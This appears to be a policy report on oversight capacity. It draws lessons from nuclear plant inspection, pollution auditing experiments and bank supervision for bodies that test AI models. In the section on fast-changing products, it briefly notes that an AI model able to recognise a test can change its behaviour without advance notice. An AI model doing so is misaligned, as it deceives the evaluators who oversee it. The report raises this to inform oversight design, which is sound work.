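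### Inspectors who live near the plant

The NRC began stationing inspectors at plants before the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* dates the first trial to 1974, and the regular programme began in 1978. After the accident, the agency extended it to every operating plant, and each now has at least two residents. They walk through the plant, watch tests and repairs, and respond when something goes wrong. A resident may notice that managers keep postponing a repair, which nobody would report to Washington. The FAA did not observe the 737 MAX this closely, and relied on documents that Boeing had not updated.

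A resident inspector who spends years among the same plant employees may also come to share their view of the plant. The NRC (2022) discourages residents from joining social activities that involve plant employees, requires them to disclose any earlier ties to staff or contractors, and moves them after at most seven years. The limit used to be five years. NRC staff (1997) thought that rule had helped keep residents objective, but they planned to try seven years to better balance objectivity with experience. Residents take time to learn a plant, so each forced move loses some of the knowledge that makes them useful.

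### The industry's own inspectors

The companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes its methods. A team of 15 to 20 people visits each plant about every two years. They watch crews handle simulated emergencies and examine maintenance, engineering, training and radiation protection. INPO then gives the company's chief executive a private rating of the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (substantially reduced safety margin). The company commits to specific improvements, and later teams check whether the improvements worked.

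INPO had about 300 permanent staff in 2007 and a budget of $81.6 million, mostly from members' dues. About a third of its technical staff were on loan from companies, typically for 18 to 24 months, and in 2006 the industry lent it more than 600 other people for short visits. Borrowed engineers already know the equipment, which solves a problem that most of the overseers in the earlier cases had. They also take home what they have seen at other plants. In January 2026 INPO still had 300 staff, plus about 60 on loan (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*).

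### Why the companies listened

INPO has no legal power over its members, and industries that promise to police themselves often don't. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 study by the political scientist Joseph Rees, gives the best-known explanation of why the nuclear industry did police itself. Another serious accident could have turned the public and Congress against every reactor in the country, so each company had a stake in how the worst plant was run. Federal law also requires all the owners to contribute to compensation if the damage from an accident exceeds the insurance of the company responsible.

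The ratings also reach chief executives, who can act on them. INPO recognises the excellent plants at an annual conference of chief executives, and told the Senate that it had honoured 31 plants at one such meeting. Those attending could work out whose plants were missing. Ellis, a retired admiral who used to run INPO, lists peer pressure among the reasons for its success, along with a shared crisis and an ultimatum that made membership mandatory.

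The ratings can have financial consequences because the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, reads INPO's evaluation reports for anything that affects whether it should cover a plant. If a company won't deal with a serious problem, INPO can go to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership, which would make insurance hard to get. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

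The threat of government action probably mattered most when a company resisted. For years INPO privately pressed Philadelphia Electric to improve its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's head then wrote a scathing letter to the company's directors, and the chief executive soon stepped down. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, William Reilly, who co-chaired the official inquiry, wanted a body like INPO for offshore drilling. But he told Reuters it would have to be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010).

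### Peers and designees

INPO and Boeing's designees are both private checks that spare the government work, but they have little else in common.

| | INPO's teams | Boeing's designees |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs the checkers | INPO and other nuclear companies | Boeing |
| What their employer wants | No accident at anyone's plant | Approval of its own aircraft on schedule |
| What they judge | How well people run a plant, often against standards stricter than the law | Whether a design meets the law |
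| Who hears bad news first | The company's chief executive | Boeing's certification unit |
| What the regulator does itself | Inspects every plant independently | Reviews the tasks it has not delegated |

The last row probably matters most. If an INPO team misses something, an NRC inspector may still find it, whereas the FAA left most certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. The NRC does delegate one job in a similar way, by accepting INPO's accreditation of the programmes that train plant workers. But it reviews the accreditation process every year, and three of the five panel members who decide each renewal come from outside the nuclear utilities.

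INPO compares less well on openness. Its evaluations are confidential, so the public cannot tell which plants it rates poorly, and it encourages companies to show the results to the NRC but does not require it. Without that secrecy, plant staff might be less candid and chief executives less willing to let in other companies' engineers. Most American utilities had regional monopolies in 1979, so they risked little by sharing what they knew, whereas an aircraft manufacturer would be sharing it with its main rival.

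### Safer plants, and a fleet that hardly grew

In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor produced 63% of what it could have generated running at full power all year, and shut down automatically about six times a year. By 2007, the median had passed 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' total radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels. These figures come from INPO. Output is not a measure of safety, but operators have fewer emergencies to handle at a plant that seldom breaks down.

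NRC data show further improvement. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reports that "accident precursors", events or faults that made reactor core damage more likely, fell by about 60% over 25 years. Since 2020, emergency shutdowns have averaged about half their 2000–2004 rate, despite a slight rise in 2023 and 2024.

It is hard to say how much either set of inspectors contributed to this change. Companies also improved their equipment, partly on the NRC's orders, and earned more by keeping reactors running. Every American plant had both resident inspectors and INPO, so there is no comparison group. The timing and scale of the change still make it likely that closer scrutiny helped.

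The inspectors also had time to keep up. The number of operating reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to about 110 in 1990, as companies finished plants they had already ordered, but that is less than 5% a year, and construction took so long that the NRC knew well in advance about each new plant. Since 2000, 13 reactors have closed and only four have opened or restarted. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites. The time the NRC spent on routine inspections fell 7%, from about 2,165 hours a year per site in 2000 to 2,012 in early 2026. With a workload this stable, the coverage ratio stays steady without special effort, so the case provides little evidence about whether the same system could have kept up with an industry that doubled every few years.

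### What both layers missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the boric acid in it had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years, and rust particles had repeatedly clogged filters in the reactor building. NRC resident inspectors worked at the site and INPO's teams visited regularly, but neither had recognised the danger.

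In 2001, after other plants found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted more time. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down, but the agency let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had made this decision largely to spare the company expense. The delay seems to reflect a reluctance to act, like that of the bank supervisors, more than a shortage of inspectors. A 2004 GAO report urged the NRC to deal with the underlying problems more aggressively.

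A second layer of inspection adds less than it seems to if both sets of inspectors make the same mistake. The NRC considered Davis-Besse a good performer, and both the NRC and INPO depended on the plant's staff to recognise a leak and record what it meant.

INPO responded better than the industry had in 1977. It wrote up the Davis-Besse case for every American plant and checked that each had acted on the recommendations. In 2003 it also began special visits to look for this kind of corrosion.

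### Who pays for the NRC

Congress sets the NRC's budget, and the agency recovers nearly all of it from the industry. Companies pay an annual fee for each reactor and an hourly rate for inspections and reviews. As with the FDA's user fees, a company pays for a review whatever the NRC decides. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Commission Loosens Rules for Faster Licensing Hearings* notes that companies developing advanced reactors pay a lower hourly rate.

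Hourly fees should help the agency keep up with a surge in applications, because more reviews bring in more money. They help less when reactors close, because the remaining owners have to cover the agency's fixed costs, which gives them a reason to lobby for a smaller regulator. Even with enough fee revenue, the agency can't hire experienced engineers who don't want the job.

### The 2025 order and the cut in inspections

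A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, required the NRC to make its licensing and inspections more efficient. In May 2025 President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, which demanded deadlines for reactor reviews, a reorganisation of the agency and a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, according to E&E News' *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up*. Under the order, as quoted in an NRC document, the agency's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". Forty-six years earlier, the Kemeny Commission had complained that the agency still wanted to nurture the industry.

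In March 2026 the commissioners approved a 38% cut in routine inspection hours but kept at least two resident inspectors at each plant (NRC, 2026). The cut would reduce the 2,012 hours at a typical two-reactor site to about 1,250. King argued mainly that safety had improved much faster than inspection hours had fallen since 2000. He conceded that the trends could not show exactly how many hours were enough. They also cannot show that plants would have improved as much with fewer inspections.

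NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says that some areas took up a lot of inspectors' time and produced very few findings. Comparing findings with time spent is a sensible way to find waste, but it works badly for rare dangers. *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026) supported most of the proposed cuts to inspections but pointed out that engineering inspections look for equipment that is close to failing, so their value shows only in an emergency. Marzano also worried about the extra work for resident inspectors and about relying more on companies to find their own faults. His colleagues accepted one of his objections and kept a team inspection of how companies find and fix problems, which staff had wanted to drop, but they made it smaller and moved it to every three years.

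The same reform raises the threshold for recording minor violations, so the number of findings will fall even if the plants get no safer. The number already depends on how hard inspectors look. It was lowest in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose afterwards. The NRC will have to watch other signs, such as emergency shutdowns, to tell whether it has cut too much. In April the commissioners voted to stop leading mock attacks on plants by 2028 and let the companies run these drills while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

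The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defends the agency's independence. At a conference in March 2026, he described its work with the rest of the government on energy goals as "purpose" and not "pressure" (*Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety*, NRC transcript, 2026). Nieh spent nearly 20 years at the NRC, then became a vice president at the utility Southern Nuclear, which lent him to INPO in 2024. As he told the conference, he knows the plants from every side, but his career also makes it harder to tell whether his judgments reflect expertise or sympathy for the industry.

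### New reactors and a smaller staff

The NRC expects many more applications for advanced reactors, which use new designs and are often much smaller than existing ones. Meanwhile, its staff of somewhat under 3,000 shrank by about 500 from July 2024 to June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirements, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026. The ADVANCE Act had given the agency new powers to hire people directly and pay them more, but by July 2026 it had used neither. It had only awarded $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 employees. Officials said they first needed to finish a planning tool to identify the most critical vacancies, but they had delayed the tool several times.

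Before the executive order, GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023) found that the NRC was already struggling to hire and keep the staff it needed to license advanced reactors. Now the agency is also replacing its rules while the people who know the old ones leave. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a proposed licensing rule of 553 pages. The NRC hopes to make up part of the staff shortage with software. Its chief data officer says that AI is shortening reviews, by months according to the headline of Graham (2026), *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*.

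In its decision on inspections, the NRC also told its staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work as its focus "shifts from oversight to licensing". This may be the quickest way to handle the applications, since inspectors already understand reactors. But it also recreates the imbalance that the Kemeny Commission criticised, and the new reactors will need their own inspectors once they are running.

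The number of resident inspectors that advanced reactors will need depends on a decision the NRC has not announced. King's paper left open whether they will have any. Two residents at each of 54 sites makes 108 people. Under the same rule, a hundred microreactors on separate sites would need another 200, though together they might produce no more electricity than one large reactor. Smaller reactors contain less radioactive material, which could justify lighter inspection, but the NRC would then lose its best source of information about designs that nobody has operated for long.

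INPO also has difficulty with the newcomers. Its influence grew among a few dozen utilities that had lived through the same crisis, whereas the new companies compete for investors and want to protect their designs. INPO is drawing up nondisclosure agreements so that some of them will talk to it. TerraPower was the first advanced reactor company to join, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. But INPO's head of industry strategy told Gallier that it had had little contact with some of the others, many of which are developing microreactors. Some developers are also seeking authorisation through a Department of Energy pilot programme instead of an NRC licence. As of January 2026, INPO had not decided what role, if any, it would have in overseeing those reactors.

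## Experiments on inspectors, examiners and auditors

To measure the effect of regulatory capacity, researchers need two groups of firms that are alike except in how closely someone watches them. The nuclear plants had no comparison group, and the history of Bear Stearns cannot show what 26 SEC monitors would have achieved instead of 13. Some studies assign firms to the groups at random. Others are natural experiments, in which an accident of history, such as an office move, creates the groups.

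### Two trials of extra inspections

California's workplace safety agency randomly selects some of the employers it inspects in hazardous industries. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces randomly selected for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Levine (2012) told a House committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the control group. The team found no sign that inspections hurt sales, credit ratings, employment or survival, though a sample of this size could miss a small effect.

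An employer could also lower its injury count by discouraging workers from filing claims. But that would mostly remove minor injuries from the count, and costs fell by more than the number of injuries did, so serious injuries probably became rarer too. The cost figure is probably less reliable than the injury count, because a few very expensive claims can change it a lot.

A larger experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat had a much weaker result. The state's pollution control board monitors about 20,000 plants, and many get fewer inspections than its rules prescribe. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to roughly double the inspection rate at 480 randomly chosen plants from August 2009, while another 480 stayed on the usual schedule. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group an inspection report came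 from.

The *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* reports the results of the final survey. The researchers had sent some plants a letter reminding them of the pollution limits, but the letter had no significant effect. Among plants that didn't receive it, extra inspections lowered average pollution by only 0.016 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The share of readings within the legal limits rose by about 2.5 percentage points from roughly 60%, but that increase could easily be due to chance. About 18% of the plants dropped out before the survey, mostly because they had closed, but the dropout rates were similar in both groups.

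### Where the inspectors were already going

When the board's officials decide which plants to inspect, half the plants get fewer than one inspection a year, while those the officials expect to be the dirtiest may get ten. The extra inspections in the experiment went to randomly chosen plants, most of which were not among the worst polluters. Duflo and her colleagues used the results to build a model of how the board and the plants respond to each other. In their simulations, plants cut pollution three times as much when the board chose where to inspect as when the same number of inspections were assigned at random.

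By that estimate, an agency that picked plants at random would need about three times as many inspectors to match one that chose well, even if each additional inspection achieved as much as the last. Few agencies can triple their staff, so choosing plants well can achieve more than any realistic budget increase. The figure depends on the model, because the experiment randomized only the extra inspections, not the ones officials chose. Duflo and colleagues also found that the board chose plants using poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

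Weak follow-up probably also limited what the extra inspections achieved. The supplement traces one plant that the board inspected in September 2008 and ordered to close the following January. The plant installed pollution equipment 16 days later. Two more inspections led to a second closure order in May, after which the plant changed its production process. The board inspected once more and let it reopen in late June. Most cases got far less attention. The board took no further action against control plants at about 83% of the points where it could have. Even after a reading more than five times the legal limit, it took no further action about 70% of the time, according to estimates in the supplement.

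This helps to explain why random inspections had such different results in California and Gujarat. The Gujarat plants already averaged more than one inspection a year, so managers learned little from another visit about how strict the board was. For many of the Californian employers, the inspection may have been their first in years. Safety hazards such as a missing machine guard are also often cheaper to fix than a factory's emissions, so employers may fix them even if they don't expect a heavy penalty.

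Better targeting could also help American safety inspectors prevent more injuries. A federal programme, described in Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, sends inspectors to workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. But inspecting the most dangerous workplaces does not always prevent the most injuries, because some dangers are hard to remove. An early version of *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, from 2017, used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries. It estimated that by targeting those workplaces, the agency could prevent 66% more injuries at the workplaces it inspected, at no extra cost.

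If an agency relied only on such predictions, firms that learned they were unlikely to be inspected could become less careful. The agency would also stop collecting evidence about the workplaces it never visited. Keeping some inspections random addresses both problems, and the Californian results suggest that random inspections can still be useful.

### An office that lost its supervisors

A sudden loss of staff had a much clearer effect than Gujarat's extra inspections. In the early 1980s, 12 regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised America's savings and loan associations, which mainly made mortgages. In September 1983 the regional bank for five southern states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach by air. The relocation packages were poor, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Only two of those who stayed were field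 supervisors, and they had nearly 500 institutions between them. Later in the decade, a supervisor usually had at most three.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) treats the move as a natural experiment, because it had nothing to do with the condition of the local institutions. The paper compares the district's roughly 170 federally chartered savings associations with others elsewhere in the country that followed the same rules. The detailed figures here are from the 2018 draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*. By the end of 1985, risky property investments as a share of assets had risen about 7 percentage points more in the Dallas district than elsewhere. The district's savings associations also grew 15% to 21% more, and used accounting devices to make their capital look stronger.

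At the beginning of 1986, the other districts agreed to lend Dallas 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. The visitors knew nothing about the individual institutions when they arrived, but examinations more than tripled from 1985, and the gap in risk-taking stopped widening. Like the 2009 bank stress test, this shows that an overseer can partly catch up quickly by borrowing experienced people, though by then the institutions had already made the risky loans.

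Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk raised the odds of failure by 30% and caused about 24 additional failures, at a cost to the deposit insurance fund of $5.4 billion. They describe the calculation as naive, but even if the true cost was a tenth of that, better relocation packages would have cost much less.

The oil and property boom in Texas in these years might have led lenders to take more risks whoever supervised them. But leaving out Texas barely changes the results, and savings associations in Arkansas took more risks than those in neighbouring Missouri, which had a different supervisor. Similar commercial banks in the Dallas district, which also had different supervisors, did not increase their risky lending. However, the move happened only once, in one region, and the comparisons cannot rule out that something else unusual about it explains the results.

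The type of staff who left may matter as much as the number. Examiners in the savings and loan system were federal employees who checked the books for technical violations and could not tell a lender to write down a bad loan. The supervisors who resigned judged the quality of loans and managers, and pressed boards of directors to make changes. Their division lost 77% of its staff, while the number of examinations per institution fell by only 28%. The 28% figure understates the loss of scrutiny, since many of the remaining examinations lasted less than a day. Slides by Kandrac and Schlusche also show that 43% of the district's examiners in 1984 were trainees, compared with 22% nationally. The study cannot separate the effect of losing supervisors from the effect of reduced examination. Still, the results fit those from Gujarat, where more inspection reports achieved little when officials seldom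 acted on them.

Distance can weaken supervision even when the agency still has staff. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* found that after a US bank regulator closed field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks nearby. The study suggests that local supervisors pick up information that banks' reports do not fully reflect. This supports the NRC's practice of posting inspectors at each plant, although the study notes that local supervisors are at risk of capture.

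### More hours for one bank, fewer for another

Most staffing changes are smaller than the one in Dallas, and their effects are harder to measure. Supervisors also spend more time on banks that worry them, so a simple comparison would make supervision seem to increase risk. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this bias by comparing banks across the Federal Reserve's 12 districts. Each district's staff pay special attention to its largest banks, so a bank that ranks near the top of one district gets more scrutiny than a bank of the same size that ranks lower in another. In an early version of the research, summarized on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2016), a district's five largest banks got 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than similar banks elsewhere.

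The banks that got more attention held safer loans and had steadier results, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. Hirtle and her co-authors found that these banks' stock returns were lower, in line with their lower risk. However, rank within a district is not random. The largest bank in a small district may dominate its local market, which could make it safer even without extra supervision.

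If a district's staff is fixed, more time for one bank means less for another. Eisenbach (2016) reports that when banks get into trouble, supervisors take hours from small banks but not from large ones. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, studied these trade-offs with a model based on the Federal Reserve's records of working hours. To isolate the effect of supervision, they relied partly on times when a bank got less attention because other banks in its district needed more.

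A 2021 version of *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* found that doubling the hours spent on a bank cut its chance of failing or getting a failing rating the next year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. For the banks with the worst ratings, the reduction was 8 points. Supervisors already gave those banks more than three times as many hours as the safest ones, but the model implies they still gave too much weight to safe banks, which weakened their response to risk by about 30%.

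After the 2008 crisis, the Fed's supervisory staff grew by about 50%, but the share of time spent on smaller banks fell by roughly half. Risk fell at large banks but rose by more at small ones, so the average bank became riskier when every bank is counted equally. A supervisor who thinks one Citigroup failure would do more harm than a hundred small-bank failures could still reasonably shift time toward large banks.

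The model also estimates that if the Fed had entered the crisis with its larger 2014 staff, bank distress during the crisis and its aftermath would have been about 10% lower. This reduction would have been useful, but it would not have prevented the crisis. That is consistent with the evidence that many supervisors before 2008 saw problems and did not act.

Larger banks take less work to supervise relative to their size. By the model's estimate, a bank that is 10% larger needs only about 6% more supervision, so one that doubles in size needs about 52% more (2^0.6 ≈ 1.52). By this measure, Silicon Valley Bank needed roughly 63% more supervisory hours to match its growth between 2017 and 2020, but its hours were cut by over 40%.

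### When the plant hires the auditor

Gujarat's pollution board also relied on private auditors. From 1996, the most polluting plants had to hire an audit firm to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the board. The rules looked strict, because an audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row and the board could strike off any firm that filed false reports.

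*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the third-party audit system was largely corrupt. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors probably skipped many of the measurements. The pollution board assumed the reports were unreliable and barely read them.

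The 2013 study covered 473 plants, and the researchers changed four parts of the audit system for about half of them. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, so the plant could not bargain over the fee or dismiss an auditor for reporting unfavorable results. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these "backchecks". The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

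Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants that had kept the old system. The readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, show how auditors had been cheating. If auditors and colleges both measured honestly, similar shares of their readings should fall just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Colleges' readings just below the limit |
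|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for these particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors also missed some very clean plants, apparently because inventing a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some cheating continued, as the table shows.

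Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the researchers had assigned them. Their reporting depended on who had hired them and who might check their work, so the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest firms.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it is harder to say how much of this was due to payment. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the bonus had no separate control group. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a surprise backcheck at one of their clients. The changes probably depend on one another. An auditor on a higher flat fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements, and a backcheck does little good if the plant can hire someone more lenient next year. Moving auditors' pay to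 a common fund might therefore achieve much less alone than the full reform did. The old system already limited auditors to three years per plant, and that had not kept them honest.

The plants responded to better auditing by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with assigned auditors, mainly because the dirtiest plants had reduced their water pollution. The number of plants within the limits barely changed. This makes sense because the board saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. It had used those penalties in the year before the study, cutting off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants. Honest reports would probably have achieved less if the board had been unable or unwilling to act on them.

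On these figures, better auditors did far more than extra inspections in the same state and under the same board, but the contrast is uncertain. The plausible effects of the inspections range from a fall of about 0.19 standard deviations to a rise of about 0.15. A few extreme readings also inflate the result for auditors, and capping them shrinks it to 0.11 or 0.14. The audit reform was cheap, paying auditors about 21,000 rupees (around $420 at the time) more per plant per year than plants had been paying, plus the cost of the backchecks. Gujarat's board later moved to make audits more independent, according to *Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a report on the experiment.

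Boeing's designees had the same conflict of interest as the old auditors, and the FAA seldom repeated their analyses. Repeating a random fifth would take far fewer engineers than repeating all of them, and the designees would not know which ones the agency would pick.

### Products that change every few months

The results on auditors' honesty probably apply best to AI, because they depend on what the auditor gains and risks rather than on the product being audited. But the backchecks worked because two laboratories measuring the same chimney should get similar results. If two testers disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous, one may be dishonest, or they may have used different methods. A regulator cannot fairly pay auditors for accuracy until there is a standard way to repeat their tests.

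In Gujarat, the colleges usually checked a reading within a couple of weeks, when the factory was still running the same equipment. An AI developer could have updated its model by then, so the second tester would need access to the exact version that the first one tested. The backchecks were also unannounced, because factory managers knew when the auditors were coming and could run their filters that day. Surprise may be less useful in testing AI, because a model that can recognise a test does not need advance notice to change its behaviour.

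Good targeting depends on experience, which goes out of date when products change quickly. Gujarat's officials knew which plants had been dirty before, and bank examiners had years of ratings. A developer's record is still some evidence of its care and honesty, but weaker evidence of what its next model can do. An overseer can partly compensate by checking things that outlast any one model, such as the developer's testing procedures and security. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, it can also visit them all, so it mainly needs to choose which models and risks to examine within each company.

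Researchers would struggle to run similar trials on AI developers. A handful of companies is too few for random selection to produce comparable groups, and the worst AI accidents may be too rare for a trial to detect a change. Workplace injuries, by contrast, are common enough that a comparison of 818 workplaces could detect a 9% fall. The bank studies suggest measuring risky behaviour instead of disasters, as Kandrac and Schlusche did with property loans.

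The savings and loan associations are also the closest match to a fast-changing industry. When the Dallas office lost its supervisors, laws passed in 1980 and 1982 had just allowed the associations to make new kinds of investment, in which most of their managers had no experience. The office needed more than two years to rebuild its staff, partly because the Reagan administration was cutting federal jobs and the office had to get an exemption to recruit more examiners. Frontier AI developers can release several generations of models in that time.

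## Government bodies that oversee AI in 2026

Three public bodies do most of the official testing and supervision of frontier AI models in the United States and Europe: a small centre in the US Commerce Department, Britain's AI Security Institute, and the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Office can order developers to hand over information and fix problems. The other two test the models that developers agree to show them. None of the three licenses models before release the way the FDA licenses drugs.

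| | US centre (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's (mid-2026) | More than 100 technical staff (2026) | More than 140 (mid-2026), with 38 more announced in July |
| Money | $10 million a year, plus $5 million from a loan (2026) | £66 million a year, about $89 million (2026) | €46.5 million, about $55 million (2025) |
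| Legal powers over developers (December 2026) | None | None | Can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict them and impose fines |
| Access to models (December 2026) | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Voluntary, including before release | Compulsory on request since August |

The staff figures are not quite comparable. The British figure leaves out policy and operations staff, while the European one covers six units, only two of which handle the rules on AI agents.

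### The American testing centre

The Biden administration set up the American centre as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The centre's staff test whether models could help people hack computers or make biological or chemical weapons.

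The centre's access to models has improved. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had updated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements let it examine models before and after release. It also leads a national security testing taskforce with members from more than 10 federal agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

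The centre's budget is small for this much work. Congress appropriated $10 million for 2026, or $2 million for each of the five companies, and the centre also evaluates Chinese models. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* mentions seventeen assignments from the president's AI Action Plan. The appropriation comes to about $590,000 per assignment, which is less than the best-paid technical experts in AI companies' European offices earn in a year.

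The centre has also had trouble keeping its leaders. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and NIST's director became acting head, according to Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*.

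In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The latest assessment on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June for anyone to download. Without published reports, outside researchers cannot check the centre's methods or compare its results with a developer's own.

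Even when the centre has tested a model, its findings may have little influence on what the government decides. In the first half of 2026 the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before it went offline, but that cabinet members and presidential advisers settled the matter among themselves. The United States can evidently restrict or delay a model, but the officials with the power to do so work in different offices from the experts who can judge the model, and they don't have to consult them.

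The White House may soon work more closely with the US government's AI testing centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October report that three senior officials would move from the centre to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, quoted former officials who said the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

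### How much larger the British institute is

The British institute has about eight times as much funding as the American centre according to the Associated Press, and almost six times as much according to Transformer. Both figures are roughly right, because the two outlets count the American money differently.

The AI Security Institute puts its own funding at £66 million a year, or about $89 million at $1.35 to the pound. That is 8.9 times the $10 million that Congress appropriated for the American centre, so the American figure is slightly closer to one-ninth of the British one than to one-eighth. The American centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Adding half of the loan gives it $15 million for 2026, and the British institute then has 5.9 times as much. The second ratio better describes what the two can spend this year, but the first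 is a better guide to the longer run because the loan will run out.

The British figure may also need to be lowered, because the institute gives more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. If all of that came out of one year's budget, the institute would have about £51 million left for its own work, which is still 4.6 times the American total.

With this money the institute employs more than three times as many people as the American centre. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of government computing. Transformer found that the developers' published testing reports for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute discovered and none from the American centre. This is consistent with the difference in staff, but the American centre may have found problems and told the companies privately.

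The institute cannot make a developer submit a model or delay a release. Developers probably cooperate partly because skilled outside testers find flaws that the companies would want to fix anyway. The institute's influence within government depends a good deal on individuals. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be the chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. A new prime minister could choose another adviser, and the institute has no statutory role that would preserve its influence.

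### What the EU AI Office can do

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained powers that the other two lack. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the office can escalate. It first asks a developer for documents, such as the results of its safety tests. If these are not enough, or if an independent scientific panel warns of a serious risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it, with access that may include the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, and in the worst case restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. At several points it can instead negotiate promises from the company and make them legally binding.

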